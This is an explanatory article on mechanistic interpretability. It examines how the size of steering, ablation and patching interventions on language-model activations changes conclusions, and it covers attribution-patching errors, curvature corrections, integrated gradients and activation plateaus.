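# How the size of an intervention changes conclusions about what directions in a neural network do

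## Directions in a network and the interventions that test them

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of this work studies directions, which are fixed vectors in the space of a network's internal states. Researchers propose that a direction represents a concept, such as the Chinese language or flattery of the user, and test this by pushing the internal state along the direction while the network runs and observing the output. The conclusion can depend on the size of the push, since a direction that seems to have no effect under small pushes can seem to dominate the output under large ones.

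### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token that could come next a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes the logits through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds numbers, using constants set during training, and passes some of the results through nonlinear (curved) functions. The size of an intervention matters because of these nonlinear functions. Without them, doubling the size would always exactly double the effect on the logits.

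Llama 3.1 8B, an open model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers. At each layer, it holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, called the activation. Picturing the activation as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions helps because an arrow has a length (the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers) and makes an angle with other arrows.

Llama, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, rather than replacing the activation it receives. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens the residual stream to a shared memory for the whole network. An experimenter who adds a vector to the residual stream is therefore performing the same operation that every layer performs.

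If d is a direction of length 1, the dot product of an activation with d gives the activation's coordinate along d. Saying that d stands for Chinese means that this coordinate is high on Chinese text and that later layers use it. Models seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains how this can work: if only a few concepts are active at a time, their directions can be nearly perpendicular rather than exactly perpendicular, and the interference stays tolerable. In this arrangement, called superposition, a push of length s along one direction also moves the coordinate along any other direction by s times the cosine of the angle between them, so a long enough push disturbs concepts it was not meant to change.

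Two recipes supply most of the directions in the literature. The simpler one takes a difference of means. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses it for seven behaviours, among them sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each of 900 questions he records the activation once with a sycophantic answer attached (h⁺) and once with the contrary answer (h⁻), and then averages the differences:

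v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Whatever the pairs have in common tends to cancel, and what remains is the steering vector.

The other method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to reconstruct activations from a long list of numbers z, only a few of which are nonzero at any time. The reconstructed activation is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a constant. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the |zⱼ|. Each vector dⱼ is the direction of one SAE feature. Zhao treats these features only as proposals, since accurate reconstruction does not show that the original network uses them. He also points out that the length of dⱼ is arbitrary unless the designer fixes it, because doubling dⱼ and halving zⱼ leaves the reconstructed activation unchanged. "Add three times the feature direction" is therefore ambiguous unless the length of dⱼ is stated.

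### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, h′ = h + αv, usually at one layer and at every token the model generates. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-2B, a small multilingual model, from English towards Chinese. At layer 18 with α = 5, the share of Chinese characters in the output reached 0.994. A random direction of equal length gave 0.027, so the effect came from the specific direction rather than from disturbing the activation by that amount.

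Ablation removes a direction instead of strengthening it. Srivastav's version moves the activation's coordinate along d to its average value μ·d and leaves everything else alone:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

On Chinese prompts, the unsteered model wrote about 89% of its characters in Chinese. Ablating the language direction in early and middle layers hardly changed this share, but ablating it at the last layer lowered the share to 17.6%.

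In activation patching, as Zhao describes it, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt that produces some behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not, then copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. For prompts about the capitals of France and Italy, the output measure might be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The patch score is the change in that measure, often divided by the gap between the two unpatched runs, so that 1 means full recovery. Scores above 1 or below 0 occur because the patched activation can interact nonlinearly with the rest of the computation.

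Each of these experiments moves the activation by some distance, often one that nobody chose with the conclusion in mind. In steering, a coefficient, or a short grid of them, sets the distance. Raj's grid runs from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Ablation moves the activation by the distance between its coordinate and the average, which varies from prompt to prompt. Some researchers ablate to zero instead, which moves it a different distance. In patching, the distance is the gap between the activations on the two prompts. A single ablation or patching score therefore measures the effect of only one size of intervention.

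### The effect curve

For a fixed prompt, layer, direction and output measure, such as a logit difference, the effect curve E(s) is the change in the measure when the activation moves by a signed amount s along the direction, so E(0) = 0. The local slope E′(0) is the gradient of the curve at zero, and it describes the response per unit of s when s is very small. The finite effect is E(s) at a stated, non-zero s.

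If the curve is a straight line, the finite effect is s times the local slope, so either can be calculated from the other. Some measured curves come close to this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for five moral concerns, such as care and authority. The paper reports that a straight line accounts for at least 90% of the variation in each of the five response curves, and uses this to justify summarizing each curve with a single slope. However, that slope comes from a line fitted across the whole range of tested strengths, so it can differ a good deal from the local slope even when the fit looks excellent, as the toy example below shows.

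### Units of size

Researchers measure the size of an intervention in several ways. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, observe that papers conventionally report the raw coefficient α. The distance a given α represents depends first of all on the length of the steering vector v. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that at α = 3, an autonomy vector of length 10.58 left the model coherent, while a deference vector of length 28.54 made its output collapse. It concludes that coherence depends on the direction of a push as well as its magnitude. That may well be right, but this pair is weak evidence for it, since the deference push was 2.7 times as long as the autonomy push.

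The length of the activation matters too. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives equations for the Qwen-2.5 models in which the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer work on a copy of the residual stream rescaled to a standard length. A push 10 units long, perpendicular to an activation 100 units long, turns the rescaled copy by almost 6 degrees. If the activation is 1,000 units long, the same push turns the copy by about half a degree, and the next layer receives nearly the same input as it would without the push.

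Differences of this size are common. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) report that activations grow in length by a factor of 10 to 100 over the depth of the network in seven models, including Qwen3-8B. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a factor of only 4.4 for Qwen3-8B over the layers it analyses, so the figure probably depends heavily on which layers are included. Raj notes that the typical length also varies between architectures. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for geometric shapes in the activations of GPT-J, Llama and Pythia. They repeated their analysis with every activation rescaled to length 1, because the lengths vary widely and a shape should not depend on them.

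The obvious remedy is to use relative size, the length of the change divided by the length of the activation: ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. Raj computes it from the average activation length at each layer, and compares layers by holding it at 0.20 while the raw coefficient varies. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales each change by the length of the activation it acts on. Within one layer, the two procedures usually give changes of similar size. On question-and-answer text, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that beyond the first three layers the standard deviation of activation lengths was at most 8.5% of their mean in its four main models, and at most 14.6% across eight. Gemma models need more care, because *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found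 their activation lengths much more variable than those of Llama or Qwen.

The unit used to measure an intervention's size can help create a misleading trend. Wu and colleagues added vectors for concepts such as Paris to Qwen3 models of increasing size. With a raw coefficient of one, the added vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. Under this procedure, the effect of steering appeared to grow steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion one. The trend disappeared when they measured the vector's size relative to the activation's. It also disappeared when they kept raw units but corrected either the output measure or the fixed choice of layer and strength, so the trend appeared only when all three choices were flawed.

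The size of an intervention can also be measured by the angle through which it turns the activation. For a push perpendicular to the activation, the tangent of this angle equals the relative size, so a relative size of 0.2 gives a turn of about 11 degrees, and 1 gives 45. Some methods rotate the activation and keep its length fixed, and for these the angle is the natural setting to report. Some evidence suggests that the information in an activation lies in its direction. In *A Geometric Account*, simple classifiers recognised concepts about as well from activations rescaled to equal length as from raw ones, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance.

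Neither of these units accounts for how much activations ordinarily vary along the direction. If an activation is 100 units long and its coordinate along some direction has a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary text, a push of relative size 0.2 moves that coordinate by ten standard deviations. The choice of unit mattered in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related directions in a model that handles images and text. The model's activations were 244 to 391 units long at the layers studied, while its difference-of-means directions were only 33 to 59 units long. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues that using the activation's length as the unit would have made each push about seven times larger than any contrast in the data.

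The alternative is to measure size in multiples of a natural spread, such as a standard deviation or the distance between two groups of inputs. In Srivastav's experiments, α = 1 moves an activation by the average distance between the two languages, which makes the sizes easier to judge. The push that produced almost pure Chinese was five times that distance, and he tested pushes of up to thirty times. He also reports relative size, because the same α corresponds to different relative sizes at different layers and in different models.

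No unit can be expected to make all layers comparable. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of SAE features, set its pushes in proportion to activation length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of its smaller model and about 188 at layer 24. The output lost coherence at layer 24, and the paper attributes this to a push 2.5 times stronger, but the push was the same size relative to activation length at both layers. It is more likely that layers so near the output tolerate less relative change.

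### A toy example

A formula with two pushes is enough to show how conclusions come apart. Let a and b be the sizes of pushes along two directions, in the same raw units, and let the output measure be

Y = a + b² + ab

The term ab affects Y only when both pushes are nonzero. The derivative of Y is 1 + b with respect to a and 2b + a with respect to b, so when both pushes are zero the slopes are 1 and 0. Anyone who ranked the two directions by these slopes would keep the first and discard the second as irrelevant.

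The table below shows how Y changes after pushes of finite size along one direction at a time. The last column uses a different prompt, for which the activation starts half a unit back along the second direction. A push of size b along that direction then changes Y by (b − 0.5)² − 0.25 = b² − b.

| Size of push | First direction | Second direction | Second direction, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
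| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first kind of disagreement is over whether there is any effect. The second direction has a slope of exactly zero at the original prompt, but a push of 3 along it changes Y by 9. Checking how well a straight line fits would not reveal this. A line fitted to b² over closely spaced pushes from 0 to 3 accounts for about 94% of the variation, which would pass the 90% test in the study of moral concerns, but its slope is 3 instead of the true local slope of 0.

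Disagreement over which direction has the larger effect follows from the same numbers. At size 0.1, the first direction has ten times the effect of the second, and at size 3 it has a third of the second's effect. The effects are equal at size 1, but this crossover also depends on the unit of measurement. If activations naturally have a spread of 1 along the first direction and 3 along the second, then pushing by one natural spread along each gives effects of 1 and 9 instead of equal effects.

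On the other prompt, even the sign of the effect changes with the size of the push. The local slope is −1 and a push of 0.1 lowers Y, but a push of 3 raises Y by 6. A researcher using small pushes would therefore report that the direction suppresses the output, and one using pushes of 3 would report the opposite, though both would have measured correctly.

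## Estimating an intervention's effect from the gradient

Measuring an intervention's effect requires a new run of the model. One run takes little compute, but comparing every component of a large model may require billions of runs. Attribution patching replaces them all with a single calculation of gradients, using the model's response to a very small intervention to predict its response to a large one. Several studies have compared these predictions with measured effects.

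### How attribution patching works

The components are usually neurons, which are single numbers inside a layer, or attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Activation patching tests them one at a time. Each neuron has a separate activation at each token, so Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single 1,024-token prompt.

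Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves every activation. For each component, δ is the replacement activation minus the original. A backward pass on the prompt that receives the patch then supplies the gradients. This is the procedure that computes gradients during training: it starts at the output measure M and works back through the layers with the chain rule, which yields the derivative of M with respect to every activation in the network at once. The estimate for a component with activation a is a dot product:

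estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all components, whether there are a hundred or a billion.

Let e(t) be the change in M when the activation moves a fraction t of the way from the original to the replacement. Activation patching measures e(1), the effect of the full replacement. Attribution patching computes e′(0), which is the local slope of the effect curve multiplied by the length of δ. The two are guaranteed to agree only if the curve is straight over that distance.

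Researchers use the method mostly to find circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task. It is still a standard baseline for new circuit-finding methods. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests a new one against two methods from this family.

### Where the error comes from

The gap between the measured effect and the estimate has an exact form:

e(1) − e′(0) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) e″(t) dt

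Here e″(t) is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes along the way. If the curvature kept its starting value throughout, the integral would equal ½e″(0). In terms of the activation, this gives the Taylor expansion

e(1) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of M for every pair of numbers in the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound the remainder by assuming that the Hessian changes by no more than some constant L per unit of distance. The curvature at t then differs from its starting value by at most Lt‖δ‖³. Since the integral of (1 − t)t from 0 to 1 is 1/6, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6.

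Halving the patch halves the gradient estimate, divides the quadratic term by four and divides the bound on the remainder by eight. The estimate is therefore reliable for small enough patches. But the two prompts determine δ, so users of the method don't get to choose a small patch.

If M(d) = 1 − e^(−d), a curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 1, a patch that moves d from 0 to 3 has a true effect of 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95. The slope at zero is 1, so attribution patching estimates 1 × 3 = 3, more than three times the true effect. The second derivative at zero is −1, so the quadratic term is ½ × (−1) × 3² = −4.5. Adding it brings the estimate to −1.5, which has the wrong sign. The correction overshoots because the quadratic term applies the curvature at zero to the whole distance, but the curve bends that sharply only near its start.

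Splitting the patch into sub-steps makes the estimate more accurate, because each sub-step uses the slope and curvature at its own starting point. Three sub-steps of length 1 contribute 0.50, 0.18 and 0.07, for a total of 0.75. Six sub-steps of length 0.5 give 0.91. Doubling the number of sub-steps therefore cuts the error from 0.199 to 0.045. This is close to the fourfold reduction suggested by the error bound, which shrinks with the square of the number of sub-steps.

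The estimate's accuracy also depends on which prompt receives the patch. If the patch moves d from 3 back to 0, the true effect is −0.95, but the slope at 3 is only 0.05, so the estimate is −0.15. Attribution patching can therefore overestimate an effect threefold or miss most of it on the same curve.

### What early tests found

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and measured effects for the edges (connections from one component to a later one) of a small model. The model had to complete the documentation of a Python function. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so a typical measured effect was about half its estimate. For the edges with the most exaggerated estimates, they moved the activation gradually from its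 original value to its replacement and found that the effect leveled off, as in the example above.

The estimates still ranked edges well enough for Syed and colleagues to recover circuits that earlier researchers had identified, by keeping the edges with the largest estimates. On two of three tasks, this was more accurate than a slower method that uses real patching. Estimates that get the size of an effect wrong can still rank components usefully, as long as the errors do not push important components to the bottom.

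They also note that the method cannot work with KL divergence, which some researchers use to measure how far a patch moves the output probabilities from those of the unpatched model. KL divergence is zero without a patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum and every slope is zero. The second direction in the earlier toy example, whose effect is b², has a zero slope for the same reason.

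Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, meaning components whose effect is large but whose estimated effect is small. Many involved attention. An attention head compares a query vector with each token's key vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, the softmax is saturated, so small changes to the query or key barely alter the weights and the gradient is close to zero. A patch can still be large enough to leave this flat region and shift the head's attention to other tokens. To correct the estimate, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

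Cancellation produced other false negatives, because a component can raise the output measure directly and lower it through later layers. If the true contributions are +10 and −9, the total is 1, but estimating the second as −9.9 shrinks the total to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

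Even without these repairs, attribution patching found the most important components of Pythia, a family of open models, with less compute than the other shortcuts tested. The researchers advise using it to screen components, then patching the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. This second stage reveals which estimates were too high, but not which important components the screen missed. Other experiments, described later, found neurons that control a model's behaviour even though gradients rank them last.

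### Correcting for curvature in the whole network

In saturated attention, the error comes from the nonlinearity of the function that the patched activation enters next. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes instead from the combined response of the later layers. For a neuron with nonlinear function f and input z, the obvious local correction is ½f″(z)δ², where δ is the change in z. In three model families, they found that the curvature of the network's final output was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z) and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Applying the local correction led to errors above 750%, far larger than those of the uncorrected estimates.

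Local corrections help when the local function causes the error. In Zhang and Wang's comparison on Pythia-410M, the method of Kramár and colleagues cut the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9% but made little difference for neurons (35.2% to 33.8%). Correcting for the curvature of the whole network reduced the error to 1.0% for attention heads and 11.7% for neurons.

Researchers can calculate δᵀHδ without computing each entry of the Hessian, which has nearly 17 million entries for a 4,096-number activation. They compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, and its dot product with δ is δᵀHδ. This requires one more backward pass than attribution patching. On Pythia-410M, it took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution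 patching.

The same term gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the quadratic term relative to the gradient estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M·δ|

They suggest correcting estimates with scores above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. In the example with d = 3, the score is 4.5/3 = 1.5, which flags the estimate as unreliable. The score for that curve is d/2, so it grows in proportion to patch size. It reaches 0.3 at d = 0.6, where the gradient estimate is a third too large.

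On Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so a flag is a better reason to check an estimate than to reject it. The score was much more accurate after Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects.

A low score doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either, because the score depends only on the curvature at the starting point. For example, the S-shaped curve M(d) = tanh(d) has no curvature at d = 0, so a patch of d = 3 gets the best possible score, 0. But the gradient estimate is 3, and the true effect is just under 1.

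### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the name task, the prompt is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the patch comes from the same sentence with the names swapped. In the year task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" and should choose a later year. In the factual task, the model has to supply ordinary facts. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The last column shows the error for integrated gradients, which averages slopes along the whole path of the patch.

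| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five sub-steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | too costly |
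| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

On the name task in Pythia-410M, a single second-order step doubled the error, and the sub-steps removed the added error. The single step overshot, as in the worked example. In the other cases in the table, one step removed between 5% and 62% of the original error.

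Errors in the estimates can change how heads rank. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated names, has a measured effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The second-order step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the score would have flagged it for correction.

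The accuracy of the gradient estimate also depends on how much of the network a patch replaces. In broader tests on factual prompts, the median error of attribution patching for attention heads was between 4% and 8% in four models. For patches that replaced the entire residual stream at a token, it was 45% in Pythia-410M and 42% in GPT-2, and the correction lowered both to about 14%. Changing a single SAE feature is a much smaller intervention. For about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2, the gradient estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects on the name task. These results are consistent with Nanda's suspicion, reported by Kramár and colleagues, that the method does worse on larger components because larger changes have more of a nonlinear effect. Accurate estimates for single features are therefore no reason to trust the gradient for a steering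 vector many times longer than an ordinary change in one feature.

### Integrated gradients and the cost of accuracy

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed integrated gradients to divide a network's output among its input features, such as the pixels of an image. They designed it to avoid a problem with relying on the gradient at a single point. For example, let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As x increases from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so an attribution based on that gradient would credit none of the rise to x.

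Their solution follows the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along it. The attribution to feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions of all features sum to F(x) − F(x′). A sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of it. The same calculation works for a patch if the line runs from the original activation to the replacement, and the estimate converges to the patch's exact effect as the number of points increases.

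When there are few points, their placement makes a large difference. In the worked example, six gradients at the right-hand ends of six equal intervals give 0.73, while six at the midpoints give 0.94. Even one gradient at the midpoint, d = 1.5, gives 0.67, far better than the 3 from the gradient at the start. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this fact in an analysis of patching. When M is expanded around the midpoint, the quadratic terms at the two ends are equal and cancel in the subtraction, so only a third-order error remains. This holds when the patch replaces the whole activation. If it replaces only the part along one direction, the midpoint of the full patch is no longer the midpoint of the partial one, and a second-order error returns.

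Zhang and Wang compared integrated gradients with their sub-steps at equal numbers of backward passes. Five sub-steps and ten gradient points tied on seven of nine tasks, and the sub-steps had lower error on the other two. Zhang and Wang also report that on the name task in Pythia-410M, five sub-steps had an error of 18.03%, compared with 18.47% for integrated gradients with 35 points, while using less than a third of the backward passes. This comparison favors the sub-steps, because integrated gradients had a lower error, 17.26%, with 10 points.

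Using more points did not reduce the error, which is odd because the method should converge on the measured effect. On the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients and sub-steps also agree closely with each other, but both miss the measured effects by about 41%. Curvature alone is unlikely to cause such an error. More probably, the estimates and the reference measurements differ in some detail of what they compute.

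The main argument for the second-order step is that it takes less computing time in large models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so applying integrated gradients to each head separately, with 10 points, takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang put this at about 25 days per task on one graphics processor, while one second-order step took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours in their larger models. However, actually patching every head takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so anyone with enough computing time to run integrated gradients on each head could measure the exact effects instead. The same is true of five sub-steps, if each head needs its own ten backward passes.

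The single step takes little compute because one Hessian-vector product covers all components together. But each component's correction then includes terms for its interaction with all the other patches, so it can differ from the correction for patching that component alone. Integrated gradients also need little compute if all activations move along the path together, but the result then describes a joint patch instead of separate ones.

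### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

A follow-up from October 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), instead uses real patching on a small sample to correct the estimates for the rest. The method, GUIDED-AP, relies on regularities in the errors. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, and across prompts of the same kind, a given component tends to err in the same way.

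For a single prompt, the method allows 256 exact measurements in each layer tested. It first ranks the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides the ranking into eight equal groups and patches a few neurons from each. It uses the median error in this sample to correct the estimates for all neurons it does not measure. The remaining measurements go to the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% on the name task, 20% on a grammar task and 26% on the factual task, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

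The sample of neurons used to compute the correction has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues computed it from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error increased in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the name task in Gemma. The errors in large estimates evidently differ from those in the rest.

To estimate each component's average effect over a large set of prompts, they measure errors on some calibration prompts and add each attention head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. This requires no exact measurements on the new prompts. For factual completion, the correction cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They project that, where the correction helps, calibration will save more computation than it uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

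The correction does not always help. It raised the error of the averages by 52% for the name task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had no clear benefit for the grammar task. Zhang and colleagues link the failure to how the calibration measurements are chosen, which favours heads with large estimates on a given prompt. A head that enters the sample mainly on unusual prompts gets a correction that does not suit its typical behaviour. The large gains on facts are therefore evidence that errors can recur from prompt to prompt, but a researcher would need to test the correction on a new task before relying on it there.

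### What a corrected estimate leaves open

All these corrections are meant to estimate e(1), the effect of replacing one activation with another. Zhang and colleagues note that the effect measured by activation patching depends on the chosen intervention and output measure. The choice of replacement also affects how accurately the gradient estimates that effect. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 7.4% when the replacement came from the same prompt with one token changed at random, 16.1% when it came from a different prompt, and 18.3% when it was zero.

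Knowing the exact effect of one patch does not determine the rest of the effect curve. In the worked example, the effect at d = 3 is 0.95. Scaling it in proportion gives 0.32 at d = 1 and 1.9 at d = 6, but the true effects are 0.63 and almost exactly 1. A push of 3 in the opposite direction changes M by −19. Corrections learned from exact measurements also do not transfer between sizes. The gradient estimate is off by 2.05 at d = 3 and by 0.37 at d = 1, so using the error measured at d = 3 to correct the estimate at d = 1 would make that estimate worse.

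The running totals from sub-steps and integrated gradients also estimate the effect at intermediate sizes. After two of the six sub-steps in the example, the total is 0.60, close to the true 0.63 at d = 1. A researcher could plot these totals as part of an effect curve with no extra computation. However, the totals stop at the replacement activation, and steering often pushes the activation well beyond it. If the curve is flat around the starting point, the slope and curvature there cannot reveal an effect that begins only farther away.

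## Why small changes to an activation often have little effect

Moving an activation often barely changes the output until the movement passes a certain size, after which the output changes quickly. Researchers call the region where the output barely changes an activation plateau, and its edge a boundary.

### Flat regions around ordinary activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, described this pattern in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They ran the model on ten-token pieces of web text, took the last token's activation near the start of the network, and rotated it towards random directions without changing its length. The KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the rotation barely rose until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They found no such flat stretch when they started from random activations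 drawn from a normal distribution.

Rotating an activation by 40 degrees moves it by 68% of its length (2 sin 20°), so this plateau is wide. Raj's relative size of 0.20 corresponds to a turn of about 11 degrees, which would fall well inside the plateau.

KL divergence makes the initial response look flatter than it is. Its slope at the unperturbed model is always zero, so the curve would start flat even if the logits changed in proportion to the perturbation. This can't explain the contrast between real and random activations, though, because both were measured the same way. The contrast also appears when the effect is measured as the distance between late-layer activations.

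In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, A and B. They replaced A with A + t(B − A) for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final activation moved. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as the last word, the plot of this distance against t in Qwen2-0.5B was flat near both ends and jumped in between. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the plot was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that prompts with similar meanings share a stable region, while a boundary separates dissimilar ones. The difference between the two plots was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

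They then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. In untrained networks, the curves were nearly straight. The jump became steeper with training and with model size, so models learn plateaus rather than getting them automatically from the architecture. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Later experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the model version or the method.

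### How layers build a plateau

In GPT-2 Large, the plateau gets flatter and its boundary sharper as more layers separate the intervention from the measurement. The plateau comes mostly from the feed-forward parts of the layers. Holding their outputs fixed at the average over the path from A to B removes it, while doing the same to the attention outputs changes little.

Differences in slope compound with depth because, by the chain rule, the slopes of successive layers multiply. For example, let 0 stand for A and 1 for B, and suppose that each layer halves small distances near either end and stretches small distances around the midpoint by a quarter. Ten such layers multiply a small change near A by 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and a small change near the midpoint by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9. The slopes at the two places differ by a factor of only 2.5 in each layer, but by a factor of nearly 10,000 across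 all ten.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) also attribute the effect mainly to feed-forward layers. They traced circles through pairs of natural activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, and computed how fast the activation a few layers later changed as they moved around each circle. It changed slowly near each natural activation and quickly somewhere between the two.

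They also made synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so each coordinate kept its average, its spread and its correlations with the other coordinates. These sat in flat regions too, but two of them generally shared one region with no barrier between them. The barrier was higher between a natural pair than between a synthetic pair 94% to 98% of the time. A flat region is therefore not unique to natural activations, although the GPT-2 comparison might suggest it is. In these tests, natural activations differ from synthetic ones in having separate flat regions.

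These regions matter for steering. In Llama, the activations of English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate regions, and moving an English activation into the Chinese region typically made the next token Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues then chose a strength for each activation that would land it at the slowest point of the neighbouring region. On web text, this reduced the share of non-Chinese next tokens to 6.6%, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. This modest gain is what one would expect if boundaries lie at different distances from different activations.

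### Which directions end the plateau soonest

A plateau need not be equally wide in every direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured its shape. They rotate an activation a by an angle θ towards a direction d:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

Here d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the length stays at ‖a‖, so any effect comes from the change in direction. They usually rotate the last token's activation at layer 2 and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves, taking the median over 30 short prompts.

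The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this response passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they measure the largest response along each direction alone and set the threshold at half the smaller one. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but some never reached it and others passed it almost at once. The chosen threshold lies partway up the rise, so the angle does not mark exactly where the flat part ends. Even a curve with no flat part would have a plateau-breaking angle.

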